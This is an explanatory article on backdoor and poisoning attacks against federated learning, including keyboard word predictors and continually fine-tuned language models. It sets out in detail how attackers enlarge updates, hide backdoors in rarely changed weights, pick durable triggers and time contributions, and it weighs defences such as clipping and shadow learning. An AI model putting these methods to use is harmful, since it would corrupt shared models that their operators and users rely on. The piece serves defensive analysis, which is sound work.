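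Attestation can verify that a phone and its software are genuine, but not why someone is using the phone. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* acknowledges that content farms could use uncompromised phones to steer a model, and leaves the problem open. Workers could keep the phones charged and connected, so the farm could gain the advantage of high availability without breaking any rule.

### Google's 2026 redesign

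In Google's new system, phones upload encrypted data and protected servers do the training. This removes much of the advantage a phone gains from being available more often, because the approved program selects which uploads to use in each round. A phone's availability still affects whether it uploads in time, but not how often the program uses its data.

For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them equally. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training a model, so phones rarely failed to finish, and fast phones had less of an advantage. At 6,500 uploads per round for 3,000 rounds, the program used each upload about 1.1 times on average, so 100 compromised phones would make about 110 contributions. In the older run, the phones that took part contributed about 2.3 times each, so 100 compromised phones that did the same would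 have made about 230.

For the English model, one phone could contribute up to eight times over 5,000 rounds of the old system, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. In the new system, the maximum was three and the shortest gap was 1,822 rounds. The average for the new run's 11.8 million uploads was about 2.8, so no phone could contribute much more often than average. Daly and colleagues made these changes to get more privacy from the same amount of noise, but they also limit attackers.

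The operator still chooses when collection ends and training begins, but training must finish before the decryption keys expire. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six days, 24 days remain for training. Late uploads have to wait for another run, so an attacker gets one chance per collection period instead of one per round. Phones no longer need to receive the model during training, so an attacker cannot watch its progress and adjust later contributions to the same run.

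Participants can no longer alter an update, because the program calculates it from their data. Daly and colleagues caution that current protected hardware has known security weaknesses. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) examines weaknesses that could let an insider with access to the servers or their network traffic learn about people's data, but would not let a phone's owner change an update.

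Poisoned data can still enter. Bell-Clark and colleagues, who work on the same platform, assume that uploads may be maliciously crafted and that some may come from fake users. Encryption keeps Google's staff from reading any upload, including malicious ones. An approved program could in principle search the decrypted data for suspicious examples, which a server using secure aggregation cannot do. Without such a check, a thousand people who typed the same slogan all week would supply a thousand valid uploads, and the program would use each as often as anyone else's.

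## What an attacker can change in a converged model, and how long it lasts

The server decides when an attacker takes part, and the timing strongly affects how long the attack lasts. Early in training, the model is still learning what everyone's data has in common, such as frequent words, so participants' updates are large, mostly agree, and soon overwrite anything an attacker adds. Near convergence, honest updates mostly cancel each other out, so they do little to undo a malicious change.

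### One enlarged update

Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this cancellation in an attack they call model replacement. Suppose *m* participants with equal amounts of data take part in a round. The attacker wants to turn the shared model *G* into *X*, which has the same ordinary accuracy plus a backdoor. If the honest updates add up to roughly zero, the new shared model is

$$G + \frac{1}{m}\,(L_a - G)$$

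where *L_a* is the model the attacker submits. This equals *X* if the attacker's update, *L_a* − *G*, is *m* times as large as *X* − *G*. The attacker multiplies the change it wants by the number of participants, and averaging divides it by the same number.

For example, suppose an attacker in a round of ten participants wants to move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53 and sends an update of +0.30. If the nine honest updates cancel, the average is +0.03 and the parameter lands on 0.53. Earlier in training, the nine might each send +0.02. The average would then be +0.048 and the parameter would land on 0.548, missing the target by an amount the attacker could not have predicted.

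Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier and on a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. One attacker took part in one round, and training continued with only honest participants for 95 more. The backdoor's success rate jumped to almost 100 per cent and then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy did not change. One enlarged update could also insert ten word-prediction backdoors, each with a success rate of at least 90 per cent, while reducing main-task accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

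To study timing, they trained the word predictor for 10,000 rounds and planted the same backdoor at different points. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds faded quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time. Alam and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier, where a backdoor lasted longer if they planted it when the model was nearly converged than when its errors still varied widely.

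Continuous training therefore gives an attacker more favourable rounds. But when many people start using a new word at once, their updates agree again. This should make a backdoor fade sooner, at least if it depends on the same weights (the parameters that training adjusts). Both groups kept the honest participants' data fixed, so their experiments do not measure this effect.

### Clipping forces the attacker to return

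Model replacement works only if the server accepts an update many times larger than the others. Norm clipping prevents this. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) consider it a necessary defence for that reason and say that industrial systems use it widely.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how many attackers or rounds a backdoor needs when the server clips updates. Their "pasta from Astoria is delicious" backdoor required an update of size 53.3 in a round of 100 participants. If the server clips each update to a size of 15, four attackers could produce that change together in one round, or one attacker could produce it over four rounds, provided the change didn't fade between them.

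With 6,500 participants per round, each contribution has one 65th of that weight, so the attacker would need about 231 contributions. In the keyboard example, 100 compromised phones make an average of 0.65 contributions per round, so they would need about 355 rounds. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it assumes that contributions simply add up and that Google's model and limit resemble those in the experiment.

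Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested clipping directly, with a little random noise, in rounds of 1,000 participants. Some backdoors still worked if attackers made up at least 50 participants (5 per cent) in a round. An attacker controlling 0.01 per cent of the population would average one participant in every ten such rounds.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, found that an ordinary attack needed 40 rounds to reach a 100 per cent success rate on all of their triggers. They had one attacker among the ten participants in each attacked round, and set the clipping limit as low as they could without harming honest training.

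Lowering a model's general accuracy, known as an untargeted attack, is harder than planting a backdoor. Honest participants constantly train on ordinary inputs, so they quickly correct errors on those inputs. Wen and colleagues describe untargeted attacks as generally infeasible in large systems that clip updates, because attackers are probably a minority. Research on lasting effects is therefore mostly about backdoors.

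### Why backdoors fade

A backdoor depends on particular values of particular weights. Honest participants, unaware of the backdoor, adjust many of the same weights to fit their own data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoor that depends on a single weight. In any round, the honest updates may push that weight back towards its old value, so the chance that the backdoor is still intact shrinks with every round.

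How fast a backdoor fades depends on how much it overlaps with honest participants' data. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifier, a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars. They suspect this is because green cars look more like honest participants' pictures. In the word predictor, backdoors faded faster if the trigger was a common phrase or the attacker's chosen word was rare. Even a poor backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single malicious contribution.

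The structure of the word predictor helps to explain why unusual triggers last. About 94 per cent of its weights represent individual words, and participants change only the weights for words in their own text. If few people use the words in a trigger, few updates change those words' weights.

A backdoor that has faded can also return. In the image classifier, the success rate fell soon after the attack and then rose again without any further malicious contribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker had found a backdoored model very close to the existing one, surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest training first moved the model to one of these, but the attack had already shifted it towards the backdoor, so it often converged to a backdoored model again. A low success rate shortly after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor has gone.

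### Backdoors designed to last

Three studies from 2022 tried to make backdoors last longer. They are now mainly of historical interest because they used small models and standard academic datasets, but later work builds on their explanation of why backdoors persist.

Most of the change in an honest update falls on a small fraction of the weights. Neurotoxin, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, avoids those weights and places the backdoor among the others, where honest participants are less likely to overwrite it. In a word predictor with 8,000 simulated devices, an ordinary backdoor's success rate took 11 rounds to fall below 50 per cent after the attacker stopped. With Neurotoxin, it took 67 rounds.

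A backdoor apparently survives some change in its weights and then fails quickly. If its success rate instead fell by a constant proportion each round, these lifespans would imply a loss of about 6 per cent per round for the ordinary backdoor and 1 per cent for the durable one. A steady 6 per cent loss would have left about 22 per cent after 24 rounds, but the ordinary backdoor had dropped to zero by then.

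Lifespans also depended heavily on how long the attacker took part. For one type of trigger, a 40-round attack gave lifespans of 17 rounds for the ordinary version and 70 for Neurotoxin. An 80-round attack gave 78 and 123, although differences in timing may explain part of the increase. With 100 participants per round and 150 attacked rounds, the lifespans were 56 and 154, even though only one update in 2,000 was malicious.

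Adding a small amount of random noise to the shared model shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, but it shortened the ordinary backdoor's only from 17 to 13. The noise affects all weights equally, including those that honest participants rarely change, so it removes some of the protection that Neurotoxin relies on.

An attacker using Neurotoxin also needs to know which weights honest participants have been changing. In the original experiments, the attacker learned this from the previous round's combined update, which a phone that takes part occasionally would rarely have. When Wen and colleagues tested Neurotoxin with randomly timed attacks, they had to use the attacker's own data to estimate which weights honest participants change little, and the model learned the backdoor slowly.

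In the attack Wen and colleagues propose, the attacker simulates the next several rounds of honest training on its own data before contributing, then chooses an update whose effect should survive them. In an image experiment with 2,000 rounds of ten participants, the attacker contributed in 100 randomly chosen rounds among the first 500. Although 100 of the 20,000 contributions were malicious, the backdoor still worked 60 per cent of the time at the end of training, compared with 20 per cent for an ordinary attack.

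These percentages come from a single run, and the advantage varied between tasks. Over five runs, the average success rate after the last attack was 74 per cent compared with 48 per cent for images, and 31 compared with 11 per cent for word prediction. For classifying tweets as positive or negative, it was 30 compared with 27 per cent. Wen and colleagues found that median aggregation and some filters weakened the attack, but a server that uses secure aggregation cannot easily use these defences.

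Alam and colleagues reported that their attack, PerDoor, was 10.5 times as persistent as an ordinary backdoor planted in the same round. They measured persistence as a backdoor's average success rate over the 5,000 rounds after insertion, not as the number of rounds it lasted. PerDoor's average was also 6.4 times that of a backdoor the attacker had reinforced throughout earlier training. Since no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, the ordinary backdoor must have averaged less than 10 per cent, and a baseline that low easily produces a large ratio.

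PerDoor's triggers also contributed to its success. They were faint patterns, calculated separately for each image, of a kind that can mislead a classifier even without a backdoor. A version that used these patterns but was not limited to quiet weights also persisted reasonably well. Alam and colleagues attribute this to the patterns' ability to fool many different models.

PerDoor would be difficult to use against a large keyboard system. The attacker observed the model in 30 rounds before acting, which is more rounds than a single phone in the keyboard example could expect to see. An attacker with 100 phones could collect 30 observations in about 62 rounds. But PerDoor also relied on an enlarged update, and Alam and colleagues tested it against two other defences, not against norm clipping.

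### Sparse and continuous attacks among four organisations

In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) simulated four organisations jointly training a model to detect incidents such as assaults and accidents in surveillance video. All four took part in each of 1,000 rounds. One organisation was malicious. It held 38 per cent of the training data and tried to make the model label incidents in dark scenes as normal. Like Neurotoxin, the attack altered the weights that training had changed least.

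The organisation began attacking in round 50, either continuously or intermittently (sparse). More than 900 rounds of honest training followed. The server used ordinary averaging, and the table gives the mean results over five versions of each attack.

| Measure | Sparse attack | Continuous attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of clean accuracy during the attack | 1.66% | 7.51% |
| Highest success rate | 56.7% | 77.1% |
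| Later rounds with a success rate of at least 50% | 3 | 8 |
| Later rounds with a success rate of at least 25% | 336 | 301 |
| Rounds until the success rate settled below 25% | 120 | 82 |

Sparse attacks were harder to notice. Even without an attack, accuracy normally varied by 2 to 3 per cent from round to round, so a loss of 1.66 per cent would not stand out, but one of 7.51 per cent probably would.

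Kaur and colleagues also conclude that sparse attacks last longer, but the evidence is weaker. Sparse backdoors exceeded 25 per cent in only about a tenth more rounds than continuous ones. When the server used FedProx, a method that keeps each participant's model closer to the shared one, this difference disappeared. Sparse backdoors then exceeded the threshold in 308 rounds and continuous ones in 316. The continuous ones also took longer to settle below it, at 136 rounds compared with 119.

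The table's two measures of duration differ so much because the success rate fluctuated. It could exceed 25 per cent in individual rounds long after its general level had settled below that.

A success rate of 25 per cent is also a low threshold, and part of it may be ordinary error, since an unattacked model would miss some incidents in dark footage. At the 50 per cent threshold used for Neurotoxin, the sparse backdoors were active in only two or three rounds after the attack, even though the malicious organisation held a large share of the data. The experiment therefore suggests that a weak effect can last for hundreds of rounds, but not that a strong one can.

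### Language models that users keep fine-tuning

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied whether backdoors persist in language models that people download and then fine-tune (train further for their own purposes). The three models tested were small by current standards, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker planted a backdoor that made the model refuse to answer whenever a trigger appeared in a film review it had to classify as positive or negative. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews, and later on programming and mathematics problems mixed with more clean reviews.

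Backdoors with ordinary triggers kept less than 30 per cent of their original success rate after both stages, and some disappeared. A trigger designed for persistence kept 99 to 100 per cent.

In the durable trigger attack, unlike in Neurotoxin, the attacker searches for a trigger that makes learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task change the model in similar directions. Later training on the ordinary task reinforces the backdoor instead of erasing it. When Cui and colleagues included the clean film reviews in the second stage for one model, its accuracy on reviews was 88 per cent and the backdoor worked every time. Without the reviews, accuracy fell to 81 per cent and the backdoor's success rate to 67 per cent. An operator who uses old data to preserve a model's skills may therefore preserve a backdoor as well.

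This seems to conflict with *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that closely linking a backdoor to the main task makes it easier for honest updates to dilute. Both may be right, because honest training changes the weights that a backdoor shares with the main task, and can move them either towards the values the backdoor needs or away from them.

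Cui and colleagues study an attacker who acts only before the model is released. They show that a backdoor can survive later honest training, but they do not measure what an attacker could gain by contributing repeatedly to training after release.

### When honest training absorbs a backdoor

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether honest training can defend against backdoors. In its setting, a model's owner assigns each training step to one trainer from a large group, so honest trainers cannot dilute a malicious update in the same step and can only undo it later. Whether this works depends on how many malicious steps it takes to plant the backdoor and how many honest steps in a row the backdoor can survive.

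One mathematical model of backdoor attacks covers two extremes. In the one that favours the attacker, partial progress towards a backdoor survives any number of honest training steps. In the other, a single honest step erases that progress, so the attacker needs an unbroken run of malicious steps. Suppose 10 per cent of trainers are malicious, a backdoor takes ten malicious steps to plant, and a finished backdoor survives five honest steps. In the long run, the backdoor would be active 47 per cent of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. Estimates of long-term exposure therefore depend heavily on how much partial progress survives honest steps.

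In experiments with an image classifier, the attack's average success rate stayed between the two extremes. When half of the 100 trainers were malicious, the average was close to the attacker's best case. Honest training alone did not protect the model in that setting, and the final success rate was 99.5 per cent. The average fell steeply as the share of honest trainers increased.

Seddik and colleagues then had the owner check a random 10 per cent of steps and select trainers less often after catching them. They assumed a check would detect a malicious step 90 per cent of the time. The attack's final success rate fell to 7.2 per cent. A federated server could not readily use this defence, because it lacks the data needed to repeat a participant's training.

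### How much of the time a backdoor is active

How often attackers are selected and how long each attack lasts together determine how much of the time a backdoor is active. As an illustration, suppose that attacks arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per round, and that each one activates the backdoor at once for *L* rounds. The backdoor is active in a given round if at least one attack arrived during the last *L* rounds. The expected number of arrivals in that period is *rL*, and the chance of none is e^(−*rL*), so the backdoor is active for this share of the time:

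$$1 - e^{-rL}$$

If each step has a probability *p* of being malicious and a backdoor survives π honest steps, the backdoor is active for a fraction 1 − (1 − *p*)^(π+1) of the time. Seddik and colleagues' formula for the attacker's best case simplifies to nearly the same expression.

The next table applies the illustration to the two lifespans from the Neurotoxin experiment.

| Average time between attacks | Active share, lifespan of 11 rounds | Active share, lifespan of 67 rounds |
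|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 50 rounds | 20% | 74% |
| 500 rounds | 2% | 13% |

A longer lifespan makes the greatest proportional difference when attacks are rare. With one attack every 500 rounds, the longer-lived backdoor is active about six times as much of the time as the ordinary one. With one every five rounds, even the ordinary backdoor is active most of the time.

If an operator releases occasional snapshots, the active share is also the chance that a snapshot from a random round contains a working backdoor. Unless testing catches the backdoor before release, an active share of 20 per cent gives a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five widely spaced snapshots contains it. An attacker who knew when the operator would take a snapshot could raise the chance by acting shortly beforehand.

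These percentages are probably far too high for an attacker who makes one contribution at a time to a system that clips updates. In the illustration, every arrival is a complete attack, but the lifespans of 11 and 67 rounds followed attacks that lasted at least 40 rounds. To complete one such attack every 50 rounds on average, the attacker would have to take part in about 80 per cent of rounds. With ten participants per round, that is 8 per cent of contributions.

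Suppose instead that the attacker contributes once every 50 rounds. Each contribution adds one unit to the backdoor, and honest training removes 1 per cent of the total per round, roughly the rate implied by the 67-round lifespan. The total would level off at about two units, whereas 40 contributions in successive rounds would bring it to about 33. If the backdoor needs anything close to 33 units to work, contributing once every 50 rounds would never activate it, however long training continued.

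Without clipping, one contribution can be enough for an attack. The "Jeep" backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds after one enlarged update, so an attacker who contributed once every 50 rounds would keep it active at least a third of the time. A few contributions may also be enough if honest participants almost never change the weights involved, as with Yoo and Kwak's rare-word backdoor. However, each round with a malicious contribution in that experiment had only ten participants.

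## How small errors in a defence add up over many rounds

In the keyboard example, 100 compromised phones make about 1,950 contributions in 3,000 rounds. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these contributions lets about 98 through, or one every 31 rounds. In 12,000 rounds it would let through about 390. A better filter would let fewer through, but the total keeps growing as long as the filter misses a constant fraction of malicious updates.

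Whether the missed updates matter depends on how quickly honest training undoes them. Suppose attackers make an average of *a* contributions per round, a filter catches a fraction *d* of them, and honest training removes a fraction *λ* of their accumulated effect in each round. The effect then levels off at the equivalent of this many fresh contributions:

$$\frac{(1-d)\,a}{\lambda}$$

A backdoor needs about 231 clipped contributions in rounds of 6,500 phones, by the rough estimate in the previous section. If their effect never faded, the attacker would supply enough in about 355 rounds without a filter and about 7,100 with one. If honest training removed 1 per cent of the effect per round, the effect would level off at the equivalent of 65 contributions without a filter and about 3 with one, so the backdoor would never work in either case. If honest training removed only 0.01 per cent per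 round, the effect would pass 231 contributions after about 12,400 rounds despite the filter. Whether a filter stops a backdoor or only delays it therefore depends on how fast honest training removes the effect.

Backdoors with unusual triggers tend to fade slowly, so they are the ones that an imperfect filter is least likely to stop for good.

### Backdoor leakage over 12,000 rounds

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this gradual growth "backdoor leakage". They trained four image classifiers for 12,000 rounds with 3 per cent of participants malicious. One classifier recognised handwritten digits, and the other three sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet collections. The server picked 50 participants per round, which meant an average of 1.5 attackers per round and about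 18,000 malicious contributions over the whole run.

The attackers added a small mark to some of their images and gave those images a false label, so that the model would learn, for example, to read marked sevens as ones. They computed their updates correctly from this data and did not enlarge them, which made the attack weaker than model replacement. But the attack never stopped, so honest training had no attack-free period in which to undo it.

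The attack success rate eventually approached 100 per cent on the digits and on CIFAR-10 with every existing defence tested. It reached about 85 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 70 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. The defences on the digits included norm clipping, added noise, a form of median, and SPECTRE, a filter that looks for statistical outliers. A version of SPECTRE slowed the rise the most but did not prevent it.

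"Leakage" describes the failure of SPECTRE better than the failure of clipping. SPECTRE removes many malicious participants and misses some, whereas clipping removes nobody.

In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues compared their own method, shadow learning, with eight existing defences. They trained for 1,200 rounds with 15 to 45 per cent of participants malicious, and shuffled the digits so that all participants had similar data. The table gives attack success rates with 15 per cent malicious participants. SPECTRE appears twice because they applied it once to updates and once to representations, the internal values that a model computes from an image before it outputs a label.

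| Defence | What the server does | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random noise to updates | 100% | 92.1% |
| Clipping and noise | Limits the size of updates and adds noise | 100% | 91.4% |
| RFA | Takes a form of median instead of the mean | 100% | 93.5% |
| Multi-Krum | Keeps the 20 updates closest to their neighbours | 100% | 92.5% |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to participants who send similar updates | 99.7% | 89.7% |
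| FLAME | Groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise | 100% | 93.3% |
| CRFL | Clips, adds noise and combines the predictions of 500 noisy copies | 98.7% | 88.4% |
| SPECTRE (updates) | Discards outlying updates | 99.5% | 87.5% |
| SPECTRE (representations) | Discards participants with outlying representations | 99.0% | 75.8% |
| Shadow learning | Combines a filter with early stopping | 0.7% | 1.4% |

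The existing defences did no better when more participants were malicious, but the 12,000-round run with 3 per cent malicious participants is better evidence that small errors add up. With 25 per cent, the model learned the digit backdoor faster than it learned to read digits, so a defence faced a strong attack from the start.

*BackFed* also found that the median and a similar method, the trimmed mean, cannot effectively stop attackers who contribute repeatedly. However, it found Krum, the method from which Multi-Krum derives, reliable against them. Krum may do better than Multi-Krum because it keeps only the most typical update in a round, whereas Multi-Krum averages 20, which gives attackers with ordinary-looking updates more chances to be included. But Krum failed against attackers who enlarged their updates for a single attack. Those updates resembled one another, so Krum tended to pick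 one of them.

### Stopping before the model learns the backdoor

If a backdoor takes a long time to develop, the operator could stop training before it does. In the digits experiment with 3 per cent malicious participants, the model reached 99 per cent accuracy while the attack success rate was still no more than 1 per cent. Stopping then would have produced an accurate model with almost no backdoor.

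Early stopping works only if the model learns its main task faster than the backdoor. With more attackers or a harder task, the operator has to stop training while the model still performs poorly. It also conflicts with the purpose of continuous training, which is to keep the model learning.

### Shadow learning

Shadow learning avoids this conflict by using two models. In its basic form, the operator must know which label the attacker wants the model to give, such as "one" in the digits experiment.

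The server continuously trains a main model on everyone's updates, without any defence. This model learns the backdoor, but it also learns from all the honest data and adapts when the data change. The server waits until the main model's accuracy on the target label changes by less than 0.05 per cent between rounds.

From then on, each selected participant runs its own examples of the target label through the main model and sends the server the average of their representations. Images with the attacker's mark tend to produce unusual representations. The server estimates the average and spread of the honest participants' values, using a method that tolerates some malicious ones, and scores each participant by its distance from the honest average. It sets the cutoff to exclude 1.5 times the maximum expected number of attackers. If up to 15 per cent of 50 participants may be malicious, the server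 excludes about 11. If the filter worked perfectly, 7 or 8 of those would be attackers.

The server then trains a shadow model from scratch on updates from the participants who pass the filter. It stops training as soon as the shadow model's accuracy on the target label levels off. The filter reduces the share of malicious participants, and early stopping leaves the remaining attackers too little time to plant the backdoor.

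When someone uses the system, the input goes to the main model first. The main model's prediction stands unless it is the target label, in which case the shadow model makes the final prediction. Given a marked seven, the main model would predict "one", but the shadow model would probably predict "seven".

If the main model's accuracy on the target label later changes by more than 2 per cent, the server treats the data as having changed, discards the shadow model and trains a new one in the same way. Each shadow model is therefore trained only briefly, even though the system as a whole keeps learning.

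With 3 per cent malicious participants, shadow learning held the attack success rate to 0.1 per cent on the digits, 0.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, 2.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. With 45 per cent, the rates were 5, 19, 22 and 15 per cent respectively. The system still classified more than 99.5 per cent of clean digits correctly.

An experiment with changing data showed why the system needs both models. Wang and colleagues cut the number of twos, threes, fours and fives to a tenth after 400 rounds, with 15 per cent of participants malicious. Shadow learning kept 99.7 per cent accuracy and a 1.0 per cent attack success rate. When the shadow model made all the predictions, accuracy was lower because the model had seen too few examples of the rare digits. Retraining a single filtered model from scratch every 400 rounds worked even worse.

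An operator who does not know the target label can train a shadow model for each label the attacker might want. After 50 rounds, the server keeps the 20 per cent of labels for which the excluded participants stand out most. With ten digits and 30 per cent malicious participants, attack success stayed near zero if the operator could rule out at least one label, and rose somewhat if it could rule out none. Training ten extra models is practical for digits, but a keyboard that chooses among thousands of words would need thousands.

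### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that the filter greatly reduces the malicious share under certain assumptions. Clean and poisoned representations of the target label must each follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve. The poisoned ones must vary less than the clean ones in every direction, and the two averages must lie far enough apart. If the malicious share *α* is small enough and the round has enough participants, then with a probability of 9/10 the share left after filtering is at most

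$$c\,\alpha^{k}$$

The exponent *k* can be any positive whole number, and the constant *c* depends only on *k*. A larger *k* requires a wider separation between clean and poisoned data. With *k* = 3, a malicious share of 15 per cent would fall to 0.34 per cent times *c*.

A second result covers early stopping in a simple two-layer network trained on examples that form clearly separated clusters. If the malicious share is at most 1/(4(*L* − 1)), where *L* is the number of labels, then stopping training after a certain number of steps gives a model that very probably labels even triggered inputs correctly. For ten labels, the limit is about 2.8 per cent, so the filter has to bring the share down to that level for this result to apply.

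The theorem does not cover the experiments, however. It requires the number of participants in a round to grow at least in proportion to *d*²/*α*³, where *d* is the number of values in a representation and *α* is the malicious share of participants. Even with only 32 values and a malicious share of 15 per cent, *d*²/*α*³ is about 300,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, whereas the experiments had 50 participants per round. The requirement also rises steeply as the malicious share falls, so the guarantee is hardest to obtain at the small shares that are realistic.

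With a success probability of 9/10, failures can also accumulate over many rounds, which shadow learning is meant to prevent. If the server trained ten shadow models over the years and each filter failed independently one time in ten, the chance of at least one failure would be about 65 per cent. The theorem allows filters to fail this often but does not imply that they do.

### Where shadow learning fails

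The server has to see each participant's update and average representation, so the method as described does not work with secure aggregation. Instead of secure aggregation, Wang and colleagues had participants add random noise to what they sent. A moderate amount lowered accuracy on the digits from 99.7 to about 98 per cent and slowed the growth of the backdoor. Ten times as much noise reduced accuracy to between 85 and 87 per cent.

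The filter also needs detailed information when participants differ. In one experiment, participants kept the digits they had written instead of receiving a shuffled mixture. The next table compares three versions of shadow learning, each revealing less about each participant than the one before.

| What each participant sends for filtering | Success rate at 15% malicious | Success rate at 45% malicious |
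|---|---|---|
| A representation of every target-label example | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| One average over its target-label examples | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| One average over all its examples | 57.2% | 73.6% |

The most private version worked fairly well on shuffled data, where attacks had success rates of 2 to 13 per cent. It failed on people's own handwriting because differences between honest participants hid the attackers. This is a serious limitation because unequal data are normal in federated learning.

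Most of the experiments also kept the malicious share the same in every round, at levels far above what an attacker is likely to control in a large system. In one exception, attackers who averaged 30 per cent of participants knew when the server was setting up its filter and concentrated their contributions in those rounds. Attack success stayed below 5 per cent while they made up less than 40 per cent of participants in those rounds. It rose as their share approached 60 per cent, then fell because too few attackers remained for the later rounds. Shadow learning also kept attack success to about 7 per cent or less when attackers trained their models to produce normal-looking representations.

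More worryingly for continuous training, attacks succeeded more often as honest participants gradually stopped writing the target digit while attackers kept sending the same poisoned images. When honest participants had half as many images of the digit one as before, poisoned images made up 26 per cent of examples labelled "one", and the attack success rate was 15 per cent. When each honest participant had only one such image left, the poisoned proportion rose to 64 per cent and the success rate to 75 per cent. Stopping the shadow model earlier reduced the success rate to 34 per cent but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

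The share of malicious participants stayed at 15 per cent throughout, but the attackers gained influence because honest participants lost interest in the digit, much as keyboard users stop typing a holiday greeting in January. An attacker who can wait may therefore get a better opportunity from a change in honest participants' behaviour than from compromising more participants.

### Adding up evidence about each participant

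Defences can also accumulate evidence over many rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) studies attackers whose changes are small enough to hide among the normal differences between honest updates. A server that judges each round separately cannot recognise these changes, and they add up until training fails.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) proposes a server that keeps a running total of each participant's updates. Honest participants' deviations from the typical update mostly cancel over time. An attacker who always pushes the same way can do damage through repeated small errors, but these also add up in the attacker's running total, where the server can detect them. If all steps were the same size, after 10,000 rounds an honest participant would be about 100 steps from the typical total and the attacker would be 10,000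 steps away.

The server must be able to recognise returning participants. If different participants can be malicious in each round, no method can guarantee that training will converge, according to *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, which suggests registering everyone in advance. That would be possible for a group of hospitals but not for Google's anonymous phones. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) extends the use of past updates to systems that select only some participants in each round, but it still needs a record of who sent each update.

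### How long researchers test newer defences

Defences published in 2026 have much better reported results than those in the 12,000-round experiment, but they were tested over far fewer rounds. *FedGraph* (2026), which protects language models during fine-tuning, was tested for 20 rounds. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) uses 50 to 120 rounds, depending on the image dataset. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) gives its final results at round 100, while *FL-PBM* (2026) and *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) go to 200.

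The longest test of a 2026 defence, in *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), ran for 300 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Attack success stayed below 6 per cent, but 500 rounds is only about 4 per cent of 12,000 rounds. None of these studies repeats the long-run test. In a longer test by attack researchers, reported in *DOPA* (2025), a backdoor's success rate stayed close to 100 per cent for 2,000 rounds under several older defences.

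Short tests usually compensate for their length with a large malicious share, often between 20 and 40 per cent, which makes them demanding. In one of the *FL-PBM* experiments, an undefended model's attack success rate exceeded 90 per cent within 20 rounds, so a defence that keeps it near zero for 200 rounds clearly has some effect. But these tests measure how well a defence withstands a strong attack, while leakage depends on what happens to the few updates it misses. With few attackers, a short test can be meaningless. At 3 per cent malicious, Wang and colleagues' digit classifier would have passed a short test without any filter, because the backdoor had barely begun to develop when accuracy reached 99 per cent.

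Results for FLAME suggest that the length of a test may matter a great deal. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds with 20 per cent of participants malicious, and the average attack success rate was 1.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 93 per cent after 1,200 rounds with 15 per cent of participants malicious. The experiments differed in other ways, including the number of participants and the amount of poisoned data, so length may not explain the whole gap.

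Over 100 rounds, FLAME caught nearly all the attackers but also excluded about 32 per cent of honest participants. The model's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 13 points lower on CIFAR-100 than with ordinary averaging. An operator can let fewer attackers through by using a stricter filter, but the model then learns from fewer honest participants.

Abacha and colleagues' own defence excludes fewer honest participants, partly because it keeps a running score for each participant. It caught 98.8 to 100 per cent of malicious updates. They argue that the rare update it misses is "too weak to accumulate meaningfully", especially since the defence catches the attacker in later rounds. Their argument contradicts the idea that leakage is inevitable, and it could be right if honest training removes the effect of missed updates fast enough.

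The 100-round test is too short to show how much the effect of missed malicious updates builds up. With four attackers among 20 participants, the lowest catch rate implies that the defence missed about five malicious updates in the whole test. If honest training removed 1 per cent of their accumulated effect per round, the effect after 100 rounds would equal that of about 3.0 newly missed updates. If it removed only 0.01 per cent, the effect would equal that of 4.8, and the difference would be hard to detect. After 12,000 rounds, the figures would be 4.8 and about 335.

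## How serious the threat is at realistic scale

Researchers disagree about how much harm malicious participants could do to a federated model in real use. Some consider these models easy to corrupt. They point out that a single enlarged update can plant a backdoor and that persistent attackers have beaten many defences in long experiments. They add that the operator may never notice a backdoor, because it does not have to lower accuracy on the main task.

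Others consider deployed models robust and reply that the experiments give attackers control of far too many participants. In published attacks, the attacker often controls up to 25 per cent of participants, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. These critics argue that simple defences such as clipping are enough against the few phones an attacker could realistically control.

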